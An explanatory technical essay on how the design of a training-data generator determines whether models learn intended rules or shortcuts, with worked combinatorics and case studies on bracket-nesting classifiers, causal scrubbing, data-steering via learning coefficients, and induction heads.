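# How the Training Data Generator Shapes Which Shortcuts a Model Can Get Away With

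## Generators, shortcuts and counterexamples

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples, each of which pairs an input with a correct answer, called its label. Many tasks have no natural stock of examples, so designers produce them using a procedure called a generator. This might be a program that writes random arithmetic problems, a crowd of paid workers who compose sentences, or another model. The probabilities with which the generator produces each kind of example form the training distribution. The designers intend the model to learn a particular rule, such as correct addition, but the model gets only the examples, so any other rule that gives the same answers on them earns the same score.

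Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. For classification, the loss is usually cross-entropy. If the model gives the correct label a probability of q, the loss on that example is −ln q, which is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. At each step, the training program computes the gradient of the average loss and uses it to move the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Every example adds a term to the gradient, so a rare kind of example has little effect on the update, at least early in training.

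Most of the relevant models are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, digits, single brackets) and keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each one. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give the other positions, then brings in a mix of their information using those weights. A second layer can build on the information gathered by the first.

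### What makes a rule a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data from a different one. Its toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures of this kind, but once the shapes could appear elsewhere, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the locations. At least three rules fitted the training pictures, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and nothing in the pictures marked shape as the rule the designers wanted.

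New pictures from the same procedure make an in-distribution test, and pictures with the shapes moved around make an out-of-distribution test. But most out-of-distribution inputs will not expose any particular shortcut. A shortcut is a rule that differs from the intended rule but gives the right answer on most or all of what the generator produces. A counterexample to a shortcut is an input on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, a full-sized star at the top left is a counterexample to the location rule but not to the pixel-counting rule.

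### How much a rare counterexample costs

Let p be the probability that the generator produces a counterexample to some shortcut. A model that follows the shortcut has an accuracy of 1 − p on the training distribution. Compared with a model that follows the intended rule, and provided that both have almost no loss on the remaining examples, it pays

excess loss = p × (mean loss on the counterexamples).

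If p = 0.1%, the shortcut is 99.9% accurate. When the model follows it with 99.9% confidence, each counterexample has a loss of −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, which adds only 0.007 to the average loss. The slight doubt on all the other examples adds another 0.001. Random guessing between two labels has a loss of 0.69 per example, so the shortcut alone removes about 99% of the loss that training could remove.

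The same arithmetic applies to testing. The chance that n test examples from the generator include no counterexample is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, because ln 20 is about 3. For p = 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 examples for a 95% chance of seeing the shortcut fail at least once, and a test set of 1,000 would miss it 37% of the time. A single failure in 3,000 looks like any other stray error unless someone already suspects the shortcut and checks whether the failed example is a counterexample to it.

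At p = 0, no test from the same generator can reveal the shortcut, even a very large one. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers on bracket strings for which counting the brackets and checking their nesting always give the same label. All of the models scored at least 99% in distribution, but they followed different rules on the excluded strings. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives an example in ordinary text, using restaurant reviews. A filter keeps only positive reviews that mention the ambiance and negative reviews that do not, which leaves 4,038 for training. A model trained on them learns to predict a positive review when "ambiance" appears, and this fault shows up only on a separate set of 4,279 counterexamples.

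Those filters were deliberate, but in practice the gap is usually accidental, and the test set has it too because the same procedure produced both sets. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes more generally that validation and test splits often share the training data's misleading correlations, so average accuracy stays high throughout model selection and evaluation.

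### Why training may settle on the shortcut anyway

When p is above zero, the intended rule has the lower loss, but whether training eventually finds it depends partly on how much harder it is to learn than the shortcut. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) assumes that shortcuts are much easier for language models, because a shortcut often needs only a shallow or local cue while reasoning must combine several steps. This assumption is plausible for most of the tasks people care about.

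Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put the trade-off into a formula. They treat a trained network as if it were looking for the shortest total description of its training labels. Each candidate rule then costs

(bits to describe the rule) + N × (excess loss per example, in bits),

where N is the number of training examples. The first term favours the shortcut and the second, which grows with N, favours the intended rule. Suppose the intended rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe. With p = 0.1% the shortcut's excess loss is about 0.011 bits per example, so the intended rule becomes the cheaper one only after some 88,000 examples. With p = 1% about 12,000 are enough. Real networks are not ideal compressors, but in tests on altered images of handwritten digits, with colour as the shortcut, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved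 between features in the order the formula predicts. The formula also has a less comforting consequence. With still more data a network may leave the intended rule for a more complicated one that exploits quirks of the training data, if those quirks improve its predictions.

The order in which a network learns features also matters. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) described how gradient descent starts with features that are quick to learn and strongly correlated with the label, which can leave too little gradient for learning the others. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of this for a small two-layer network. The label depends on whether two input bits differ, so neither bit alone predicts it. A third bit agrees with the label except in a small share of examples, the counterexamples. The network learns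 to use the third bit exponentially fast. It soon classifies the agreeing examples with a wide margin, so their gradients shrink and the network loses most of the training signal for the intended rule. Accuracy on the counterexamples tends to zero, even with enough data for the network to have learned the intended rule if the third bit had carried no information. The proof requires the share of counterexamples to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. In simulations with a larger fixed share, the network did learn the intended rule, although some of its neurons continued to compute the shortcut.

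So counterexamples supply little of the gradient at the start, but this may change later in training. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) measured what happens later, using transformers trained to classify the sum of five integers as odd or even. The shortcut was to report whether the largest integer was odd or even. A run counted as a success if at some point it classified all 2,048 test counterexamples correctly.

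| Share of counterexamples in training | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 runs | 0 of 30 runs |
| 30% | 2 of 30 runs | 13 of 30 runs |
| 10% | 0 of 30 runs | 23 of 30 runs |

The two-layer models did better when the shortcut was more tempting. Chou and Hoang explain this by saying that once the shortcut has driven the loss on the agreeing examples to nearly zero, the counterexamples produce the stronger gradients, which can reorganise a model that has enough layers. At 10% counterexamples, their gradient was about 17 times as strong as that of the agreeing examples in the two-layer models, with a wide spread between runs. In the one-layer, one-head models it was about 9 times as strong, but there were nine agreeing examples for every counterexample and the two gradients pointed in almost opposite directions, so they seem to have roughly cancelled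 out and stalled training.

These results call for some caution, partly because Chou and Hoang describe their evidence on the mechanism as correlational. At 50% the shortcut has no predictive value, so the two-layer failures there must come from the difficulty of the task. Also, 10% is a hundred times the p of the worked example. At p = 0.1%, their training set of 16,384 lists would hold about 16 counterexamples, few enough for a network to memorise.

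Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) survey the wider field in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. The survey attributes shortcuts to biased data selection, datasets too small to rule out the simpler hypothesis, and networks' preference for features that are easy to extract over features that predict better. It also reports that traces of the easy features tend to remain after a model has learned the better ones, as they did in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations.

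### Hard cases are a different matter

A hard case is an example on which the intended rule needs a lot of computation, such as a long chain of steps or combining information from far apart in the input. Hard cases and counterexamples often coincide because many shortcuts are simplified versions of the intended rule that work only on small problems, but an example can be one without being the other. In Chou and Hoang's task, the list 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 is a counterexample because its sum is odd and its largest number is even, but it is no harder to add up than 3, 2, 0, 0, 0, which is not a counterexample. A list of fifty numbers would be harder to add up than either, but the shortcut would still give the right answer if the sum and the largest number were both odd.

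Adding hard cases can backfire. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) enriched a training set with bracket strings that were hard to classify with the intended rule but got the same label from the shortcut. All 100 models trained on this set learned the shortcut.

Results also depend on capacity, meaning the hardest instances that a model of a given size and depth can solve with any weights. No choice of data will help beyond that limit. Chou and Hoang's one-layer models were within it, since a third of the one-head runs succeeded at the 50% setting. The other settings changed the rule that training found.

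### Three ways to change the data

The most direct intervention is to change which examples the generator can produce and how often. If p is zero, one of these has to change. For the restaurant reviews, the designers would have to stop filtering out negative reviews that mention the ambiance and positive reviews that don't.

Balancing changes the frequencies of examples the generator can already produce. Class balancing sets how often each label or answer appears. Cue balancing samples examples so that a cue, a feature that predicts the label without being what makes it correct, no longer predicts it. A set of reviews can be class-balanced, with exactly half positive and half negative, while the word "ambiance" still predicts every label. Since balancing multiplies existing frequencies, it cannot raise p from zero. Even when p is above zero, balancing has had mixed results. According to *The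 Clever Hans Mirage*, showing a model the under-represented group more often, or weighting that group's loss more heavily, can make accuracy on the worst-performing group fall again late in training. Chou and Hoang found that their two-layer models did worst when the cue was exactly balanced, although they did not test the usual reweighting methods.

Adversarial data mixing adds examples because a known shortcut, or the current model, gets them wrong. Designers who know the shortcut can write counterexamples to it directly. Those who don't can search for the model's errors and train on them, which raises the share of counterexamples even if no one has identified the shortcut. If the original generator never produces counterexamples (p = 0), the search has to reach beyond it.

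### Evidence about the mechanism

A model that scores better after such a change may have learned the intended rule, picked up a second shortcut that covers the new examples, or memorised those examples. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports large gains from training on synthetic problems about cause and effect, and notes that earlier work with similar gains had not checked whether those gains came from reasoning or shortcuts.

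An out-of-distribution test made of counterexamples is the first check, and often the most informative. It shows which rule the model's answers agree with on those inputs. To learn how the model produces them, researchers intervene on the learned mechanism, the computation inside the trained model. In ablation, they remove a part, for instance by setting an attention head's output to zero or to its average, and see what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, they save some of the model's activations on one input and insert them while it processes another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If inserting one head's activations from the Louvre run moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that head carries information about the landmark.

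Patching activations from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching in the other direction tests whether the normal activations are necessary for it. For a suspected shortcut, the natural pair is two inputs that have the same correct answer but for which the shortcut gives different answers, such as the lists 3, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 4, 1, 0, 0, 0.

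Heimersheim and Nanda warn of two limits to these methods. A patching result holds only for the kind of prompts tested, and backup heads can take over when a researcher disables the main ones, which makes important heads look dispensable. The choice of inputs mattered a lot when Li and colleagues forced every attention head in their bracket models to spread its attention evenly. In-distribution accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on the counterexamples changed substantially, falling in some models and rising in others.

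## Balanced brackets: counting instead of checking the nesting

A string of round brackets is nested if every closing bracket pairs up with an earlier opening one and no bracket is left over, as in `(()())`. The intended rule is to read the string from left to right and keep a running count, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing bracket. The string is nested if the count never drops below zero and ends at zero.

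The equal-count shortcut tests only whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets match. It correctly accepts `(()())` and rejects `((()`, but it also accepts `())(()`, where the running count drops to −1 at the third bracket. Every string it gets wrong has equal totals and a running count that drops below zero. It never rejects a correctly nested string, because such a string always has equal totals.

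### How often a random string exposes the shortcut

Brackets make a good test case because simple combinatorics gives the exact share of counterexamples. Suppose a generator writes 40 brackets and picks each one by a fair coin toss. There are 2^40 possible strings, about 1.1 trillion, all equally likely. A string with equal totals has opening brackets in 20 of its 40 positions, and the number of ways to choose those positions is the central binomial coefficient,

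C(40, 20) = 137,846,528,820, or 12.5% of all strings.

To find how many of these are nested, subtract the ones that dip below zero. Take a string with equal totals that dips, find the point where its running count first reaches −1, and flip every bracket after that point. The flipped part used to bring the count from −1 up to 0 and now takes it from −1 down to −2, so the new string has 19 openings and 21 closings. Conversely, every string with 19 openings and 21 closings must pass through −1, and flipping everything after its first visit there gives back exactly one string with equal totals that dips. There are therefore C(40, 19) = 131,282,408,400 counterexamples, which leaves

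C(40, 20) − C(40, 19) = C(40, 20) / 21 = 6,564,120,420 nested strings.

This is the twentieth Catalan number, and it amounts to 0.6% of all strings.

With so few nested strings, a model could score 99.4% by always answering "not nested", while the counting shortcut would score 88.1%. Designers usually deal with this by balancing the classes, so that half the examples are nested strings and half are random strings that are not nested. Of the non-nested strings, 12.0% have equal totals. Since non-nested strings make up only half of the data, p, the share of counterexamples, is 6.0%, and the shortcut scores 94.0%. Class balancing lowers the constant answer's score to 50%, but it also halves the share of counterexamples, from 11.9% to 6.0%.

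A model can improve on this without tracking the nesting by also checking that the string begins with an opening bracket and ends with a closing one, as every nested string must. If a string has equal totals and passes both checks, the 38 brackets in between must contain 19 of each kind, so there are C(38, 19) = 35,345,263,800 such strings. Subtracting the nested ones leaves 28.8 billion, or 2.6% of all non-nested strings.

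| Rule | Share of non-nested strings it wrongly accepts | Accuracy with balanced classes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal totals | 12.0% | 94.0% |
| Equal totals, opening bracket first | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| Equal totals, opening bracket first, closing bracket last | 2.6% | 98.7% |

Even at a score of 98.7%, training still has a fair amount to gain. A model that uses only the totals does best by giving each equal-count string an 89% chance of being nested, for an average loss of 0.19. Adding both end checks lowers the loss to 0.06, which is still well above zero. In testing, about 50 random strings give a 95% chance of catching the plain shortcut, and about 230 give the same chance of catching the version with both end checks.

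### A classifier that learned both tests

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a small bracket classifier on data that did contain counterexamples to the equal-count shortcut. The model was a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer, and each position could attend to both earlier and later ones. Its training set held 100,000 strings of up to 40 brackets. About 92% were random strings of even length, and Redwood oversampled the correctly nested ones until they made up about 26% of the data. The rest were special cases, such as the empty string and strings of odd length, plus adversarial strings that had fooled other models. If the random strings were drawn uniformly, at least about 8,000 of them were counterexamples, not counting any adversarial ones.

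The model classified 99.99% of random strings correctly. Checking only the bracket at each end and whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal would have misclassified about 2% of them, so the model must have learned something closer to the intended rule. It still did poorly on the adversarial strings.

Redwood then worked out how the model produced its answers. Heads are numbered by layer and position, starting from zero:

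- Head 0.0 averages over the brackets from its own position to the end of the string, which gives the proportion of openings in that stretch.
- Small feed-forward networks in the first two layers turn these proportions into yes-or-no results. At the first bracket, they test whether the proportion for the whole string is exactly half. At every position, they test whether the proportion is at most half. This is the nesting condition read from right to left.
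- Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the count test to the position where the model gives its answer, and head 2.1 does the same for the nesting test. If either test fails, the answer is "not nested".

Head 2.0, one of the count heads, also pushed towards "not nested" when a string had equal totals but began with a closing bracket. A complete nesting test makes this check redundant, but the check takes little computation and, at length 40, catches 52.5% of all the counterexamples to the equal-count shortcut. The model kept it alongside its nesting test, which was somewhat inaccurate because head 0.0 spread part of its attention over earlier brackets. Redwood expects imperfections of this sort to account for some of the model's errors.

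Redwood tested this account with a method it describes in *causal scrubbing*. The researcher first writes down what information each part of the model is supposed to carry. The program then runs the model, replacing each part's activations with those from another input, chosen at random from the inputs for which that information is the same. For instance, it may replace the output of a supposed count head on one equal-count string with its output on another. Parts that are supposed to be irrelevant get activations from any random input. If the account is right, the swaps should not make the model perform worse.

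Redwood reported the result as a percentage of loss recovered:

1 − (loss after swapping − original loss) / (loss when the model's outputs are shuffled among the inputs).

The shuffled loss was 4.30. The broad account, with two count heads and one nesting head, recovered 88%, and adding the first-bracket check raised this to 93%. A detailed account that also specified where the heads get their information recovered 72%.

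These percentages make the results look better than they are. The model's predictions are very confident, so shuffling its outputs produces a very large loss, and almost any hypothesis looks good by comparison. The 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22, while always predicting a 26% chance that a string is nested gives a loss of only 0.57. Redwood warns that the percentage is not very meaningful as a fraction and is best used to compare hypotheses. Even comparisons can mislead. In two variants, Redwood sampled the inputs to head 2.1 in smaller pieces, and the percentage rose from 77% to 81% and 84%. Redwood discounts both gains because mixing more inputs had diluted signals that the hypothesis left out.

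The version of the account that scored 88% was wrong about the first bracket, but Redwood noted that the score alone would not have shown that it needed fixing. "Equal totals" and "equal totals with an opening bracket first" disagree on only about 6% of random strings of length 40. An explanation tested on the generator's output can therefore contain a shortcut too.

### When the generator leaves out every counterexample

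Li and colleagues instead removed all the counterexamples. Their generator picked an even length between 2 and 40, usually close to 21. Half the strings were nested, and the other half were random, with any that had equal totals thrown out. This left 200,000 distinct training strings, which each model saw five times. Both the nesting rule and the equal-count rule score 100% on such data, so p is zero. To test which rule a model had learned, they used 1,000 excluded strings, all with equal totals and none nested. A model scores 100% on this test if it follows the nesting rule, which rejects every string, and 0% if it follows the equal-count rule, which accepts them all.

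The 270 models had one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and three settings of weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero during training. Li and colleagues trained each combination with five random initialisations and three orderings of the data. The models clustered by their answers on the excluded strings. Models in one cluster followed equal-count, and those in another followed nesting, at least approximately. Models in a small third cluster accepted any excluded string that began with an opening bracket.

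| Layers | Models | Exactly 0% on excluded strings | First-symbol rule | At least 90% on excluded strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

Most of the remaining models were somewhere in between, and only three of the 270 rejected every excluded string.

The first-symbol cluster scored about 55%, which matches the fraction of counterexamples that begin with a closing bracket. With n pairs of brackets, that fraction is (n + 1)/2n, or 55% for strings of about 21 brackets. These models can't have used the same rule in distribution, where it would be right on all the nested strings but only half of the others, for an accuracy of 75%. Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned the first-symbol rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on the kind of strings they were trained on. In support, they found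 that many one-layer models passed through a stage with the same 55% score. Weight decay tends to remove leftover circuitry, and all 18 models in the cluster were trained without it. The mechanism is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, a rule with no visible effect on in-distribution answers can determine the answers elsewhere.

The results depended heavily on the number of layers, while the number of heads made no significant difference. No one-layer model learned nesting, possibly because one layer is too shallow, in which case different data would not have helped. Two-layer models leaned most towards nesting, with only 2% scoring below 20% on the excluded strings. Three-layer models varied widely. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one token at a time and updates a memory after each token, all scored above 60%, which suggests that the rule a model learns from the same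 data also depends on its architecture.

Weight decay made the models more consistent, but which rule it favoured depended on depth. It pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards the equal-count rule and two-layer models towards the nesting rule. At the strongest setting, all the two-layer models learned nesting. Which rule is simpler therefore seems to depend on the network implementing it.

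Chance also had a large effect. Changing only the initialisation or only the order of the data often moved accuracy on the excluded strings by 10 percentage points or more, and in the most extreme cases by over 90. A designer who trained just one of these models could not have told from its in-distribution accuracy which rule it had learned. Stopping training once that accuracy levelled off would also have been risky, because the models that ended up checking the nesting often settled on that rule long afterwards.

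### Reading the rule from the attention heads

Even if the excluded strings were unavailable, the model's internals might show which rule it had learned. Using only in-distribution strings, Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention, at the end of the string, separated positions where the running count was below zero from the other positions. Among the two- and three-layer models, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% on the excluded strings. About a third of the models that scored above 50% had no such head, so the method missed them.

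A head of this kind is a useful sign that a model follows the nesting rule, but it need not be part of the mechanism behind it. When Li and colleagues evened out the attention of every head, the effect depended on how the heads had behaved on the excluded strings. Accuracy on those strings fell in models with heads that attended to the positions below zero, as would be expected if such heads supported the nesting rule. It rose in models with heads that attended to the remaining positions, so those heads had been interfering with the rule even though they were also more common in models that followed it. Li and colleagues suspect that they are either a side effect of learning to check the nesting or a component that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. The heads' in-distribution behaviour did not reveal which ones were harmful. When Li and colleagues classified the heads by that behaviour,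 accuracy on the excluded strings tended to fall whichever pattern the heads showed, and some heads changed their pattern between the two sets of strings.

Theory also gives reason to treat a missing attention pattern as weak evidence that a model lacks the nesting rule. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a related task, predicting the next bracket in a string with several types of bracket. They proved that a two-layer transformer can do this optimally with many different attention patterns in its second layer, including a uniform one. In their experiments, models with at least 97% accuracy had very different patterns, and most did not attend to the last unmatched opening bracket, which a textbook algorithm would use.

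Li and colleagues repeated the study with English sentences, training models to turn a statement into a yes-or-no question. For "The dog will chase the cat that can swim", the intended rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, "will", to the front. A shortcut moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The main auxiliary always came first in the training sentences, so the two rules agreed. They disagree on sentences such as "The dog that can swim will bark", where the shortcut moves "can". The 79 models differed only in their random seeds and all had perfect accuracy in distribution, but they again formed two clusters, one for each rule. Attention heads that attended to the main auxiliary were more common in models that followed the intended rule. Disabling these heads changed almost nothing, which could mean that the models don't depend on them or that other heads compensated.

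### Steering the choice without a single counterexample

The obvious fix for Li and colleagues' generator is to stop discarding strings with equal totals. Wang and Murfet asked whether changing the frequencies of strings on which both rules agree could make a network learn one rule over the other. This question matters when designers can't produce counterexamples or don't know what they look like. Their method, which they also used to strengthen or suppress a copying mechanism in a small language model, relies on two measurements.

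One is the local learning coefficient, written λ, which measures how much the weights can vary around a solution without raising the loss much. It is defined using the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small tolerance of the solution's own loss. As the tolerance approaches zero, halving it shrinks this volume by a factor of 2^λ. For a model with a single weight w and a loss of w², the volume shrinks by a factor of √2, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, which is flatter near the bottom, λ is 1/4. A low coefficient means that many small changes to the weights raise the loss very little, and in the theory, such solutions count as simpler.

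The coefficient matters because of a result about Bayesian learning, where the data determine how probable each region of weight settings is. For two solutions A and B and N training examples, and leaving out smaller terms,

ln(probability of A / probability of B) ≈ N × (loss of B − loss of A) + (λ of B − λ of A) × ln N.

The nesting and equal-count rules both have zero loss on Li and colleagues' data, so the first term disappears and the solution with the lower coefficient is more probable. With N = 200,000, a difference of 1 in the coefficient makes the simpler solution 200,000 times as probable. Networks trained by gradient descent do not literally sample from this distribution, and Wang and Murfet treat the correspondence between training and sampling as a hypothesis with some evidence behind it.

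The other measurement, susceptibility, comes from *Structural Inference*, by Baker, Wang and colleagues. In the bracket experiment, a solution's susceptibility to a string is the rate at which the solution's coefficient would rise if that string became slightly more common. To estimate it, Wang and Murfet made many small random changes to a trained model's weights and recorded how the loss on that string varied with the overall loss. Even when both rules give a string the same label, the loss on that string can be much more sensitive to these changes in a nesting model than in an equal-count model.

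To favour nesting, they wanted to lower the coefficient of the nesting solution and raise that of the equal-count solution. Under some simplifying assumptions, the smallest change to the data that does this gives each string extra weight in proportion to

susceptibility of the equal-count solution − susceptibility of the nesting solution.

They measured susceptibilities on 1,024 training strings in 30 of Li and colleagues' models, then compared the three models that scored highest on the excluded strings with the three that scored lowest. Two kinds of string stood out, and both the nesting rule and the equal-count rule reject every string of either kind. The "almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(())))`. The theory predicted that adding them would raise the coefficient of the nesting solution and so favour equal-count. In the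 "almost equal" strings, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two, and the running count is below zero at least as often as above it, as in `))()`. The theory predicted that adding these would raise the coefficient of the equal-count solution and so favour nesting.

Wang and Murfet built two new training sets from the original. In one, they replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 non-nested strings with two copies each of 18,300 almost nested strings. In the other, they removed about two thirds of the non-nested strings and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal strings. They trained 100 models on each of the three datasets, using ten initialisations and ten data orders.

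On the original data, mean accuracy on the excluded strings was 0.310. Most models followed equal-count, and some followed nesting. With the almost nested strings, accuracy fell to 0.004, and all 100 models followed equal-count. With the almost equal strings, accuracy rose to 0.497.

Wang and Murfet also re-estimated the coefficients for 15 of the original models on the new data to check whether the values had moved as predicted. For the almost nested strings, the coefficient did move as predicted, rising substantially in models that followed nesting and hardly changing in models that followed equal-count. A likely reason is that the running count in these strings stays at or above zero until the last two brackets, so a model that looks for dips below zero has very little evidence to use.

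The almost equal strings worked, but not in the way the theory predicted. They were expected to make the equal-count solution more complex, but the coefficient fell in all the models, most of all in those that followed nesting. The strings had made nesting easier instead of making the shortcut harder. This makes sense in hindsight, since a string that spends much of its length below zero contains many violations for a nesting model to detect. The intervention still succeeded because the gap between the two solutions moved in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that the prediction failed because susceptibilities describe very small changes to the data, and replacing most of the non-nested strings is a large one. The intervention's success therefore supports the theory less than it would appear from the accuracy figures alone.

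The almost equal strings also had a smaller effect, which Wang and Murfet attribute to how common they already were. Among 100,000 random strings, about 3,700 are almost equal and only about 500 are almost nested, so extra copies of the rarer kind change the data more.

A mean of 0.497 is also hard to interpret. Half the models could be following nesting perfectly, or many could be following it partly. A model that only compares the totals and checks the first bracket, without testing nesting, would score about 55% on the excluded strings. Based on the spread of scores, Wang and Murfet think the shift reflects more models learning nesting, but they did not look for nesting heads in the retrained models.

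## Copying from context: a fixed position instead of a search

Language models often have to copy something from earlier in a text, such as a surname that appeared once a few paragraphs back. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, reduced this to a small task. A special token, the trigger, appears twice in a sequence of otherwise random tokens, and the model must output the token that followed it the first time. In

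`D K B A X C F E A`

the trigger is A and the correct output is X. The intended rule is to search for the earlier A and copy the token after it.

The generator always puts the same number of random filler tokens, ℓ, before the first trigger and between the first answer and the second trigger. The answer is at position ℓ + 2 and the second trigger is at position T = 2ℓ + 3, so the answer is always at position (T + 1)/2. In the example, ℓ is 3 and the answer is the fifth of nine tokens. A model that copies the token at the halfway position scores 100% in training without using token identities to find the answer. The sequence `D A X K B C F E A` is a counterexample, since the answer is still X but the shortcut outputs B. The generator never produces such a sequence, so p is zero.

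### How an induction head finds the answer

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If A X occurred earlier and the current token is A, it predicts X. It usually works together with a head in an earlier layer:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head makes each position attend to the one before it and store a copy of that token. Position 5 of the first example now holds its own token, X, and a record that A came before it.
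2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 9 looks for positions whose stored previous token matches the current token, A. Position 5 matches.
3. The head copies position 5's own token, which makes X the likely next token.

None of these steps depends on the spacing. In the counterexample, the record of a preceding A is at position 3, and the head finds it there. The search needs the stored copies, so a transformer generally needs two layers for it. A single layer would need an exponentially larger list of activations at each position, according to work reviewed in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025).

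### Why varied spacing favours the search

Kawata and colleagues' theoretical model has only one layer, but its input at each position includes the previous token, so step 1 is already done. The model also has a separate input for every position, so it has no built-in way to represent "halfway". It has to learn the shortcut as separate links, from position 9 to 5, 11 to 6, 13 to 7 and so on. If ℓ is always 3, every training example strengthens the link from 9 to 5. If ℓ varies, only some of the examples strengthen any given link, while all of them still strengthen the search.

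Short sequences have more influence than long ones. At the start of training the model spreads its attention evenly, so the answer gets 1/T of the weight, and the first update shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ. If q_ℓ is the probability that the generator picks filler length ℓ, then the strongest positional link, relative to the search, has a strength of about

R = (largest value of q_ℓ/ℓ) / (sum of q_ℓ/ℓ over all ℓ).

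Kawata and colleagues call this the max-sum ratio. When ℓ is always 3, the largest term is also the whole sum and R is 1. When ℓ is equally likely to be any whole number from 3 to 8, the probabilities cancel, leaving

R = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) = 0.27.

| Filler lengths | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|
| Always 3 | 1.00 |
| 3 or 4, equally likely | 0.57 |
| 3 to 8, equally likely | 0.27 |
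| 13 to 18, equally likely | 0.20 |
| 3 to 8, probability proportional to ℓ | 0.17 |

The last two rows have as many different lengths as the row above them, but they score lower because the shortest sequences have less influence.

Kawata and colleagues proved that the trained model changes its method when R crosses a threshold of order 1/k, where k is the number of different trigger tokens. If R is below some constant divided by k, the model learns the search and answers correctly for every combination of filler lengths that fits its context. If R is above another, larger constant divided by k, it fails on some sequences with unequal spacing. The threshold depends on k because the model has to learn the match for each trigger separately, from 1/k of the examples, while it learns a positional link from all of them. Doubling the number of triggers therefore halves the threshold. The theorem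 doesn't give usable values for the constants, so it can't settle whether 0.27 is low enough for, say, three triggers.

Widening the range of lengths can be a very inefficient way to lower R. Suppose there are ten triggers and the threshold is exactly 1/10. With equally likely lengths starting from 1, the generator would need every length up to 12,367. Starting from 10, it would need only lengths 10 to 26. Kawata and colleagues worked out which distribution uses the least compute, assuming that the compute for a sequence grows with ℓ². It uses lengths 1 to 10 with probabilities proportional to ℓ, for an average ℓ² of 55, compared with 348 for equally likely lengths from 10 to 26. This calculation leaves out how many examples the model needs. The theorem also assumes filler lengths of at least 4, so it doesn't cover the shortest sequences in this distribution.

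In all of these distributions, p is zero. As with Wang and Murfet's bracket strings, the generator influences which rule the model learns by changing the examples on which both rules agree.

### What the proof assumes and what the experiments found

The proof supplies the previous token and also simplifies training to two updates. All weights start at zero, then one large gradient step sets the weights that control what the model copies, and a second step sets the weights that control where it attends. The vocabulary has to be much larger than both the number of triggers and the sequence length, and triggers never appear among the filler. Kawata and colleagues proved the result for unlimited data and then for a large enough finite sample. Neither version covers what might happen later in a long training run.

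They first tested the theory on the same one-layer model, with 8,192 training sequences and minimum and maximum filler lengths between 3 and 15. The test sequences had total lengths seen in training but unequal spacing. Accuracy on them tended to rise as the maximum length increased, and the model needed a wider range to succeed when there were more triggers. The errors also matched the theory. Models trained on a narrow range often output the token at the halfway position or at the earliest position where an answer had appeared in training. Both errors became rarer as the range widened.

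The attention weights also give direct evidence about this model's mechanism. With ℓ fixed at 3, they contained a strong link from position 9 to position 5 and a weaker match between triggers. With lengths from 3 to 8, the positional links were spread out and the trigger match dominated. So the two methods coexist in the weights, and the spacing determines which is stronger.

A second experiment used a three-layer transformer with all its weights trained as usual and no previous-token input. Accuracy again rose as the spacing became more varied, though the transition was less sharp. This evidence is weaker because training stopped once in-distribution accuracy passed 90%, so the models might have changed rules later, as many bracket models did. The task also had only one trigger token, so a model could pass the test by always looking for that token, without comparing anything with the current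 token. The scores show that these models relied less on position, but not that they had general induction heads.

Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, found a similar benefit in eight-layer transformers that had to copy a block of tokens after a delay. They trained models on delays from zero to a maximum of 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50 tokens, then tested them on longer delays. A wider training range improved total accuracy on the unseen delays, but by less than the range had grown. Models with rotary position embeddings, which most large language models use, generalised worst, and models with no explicit position information generalised best.

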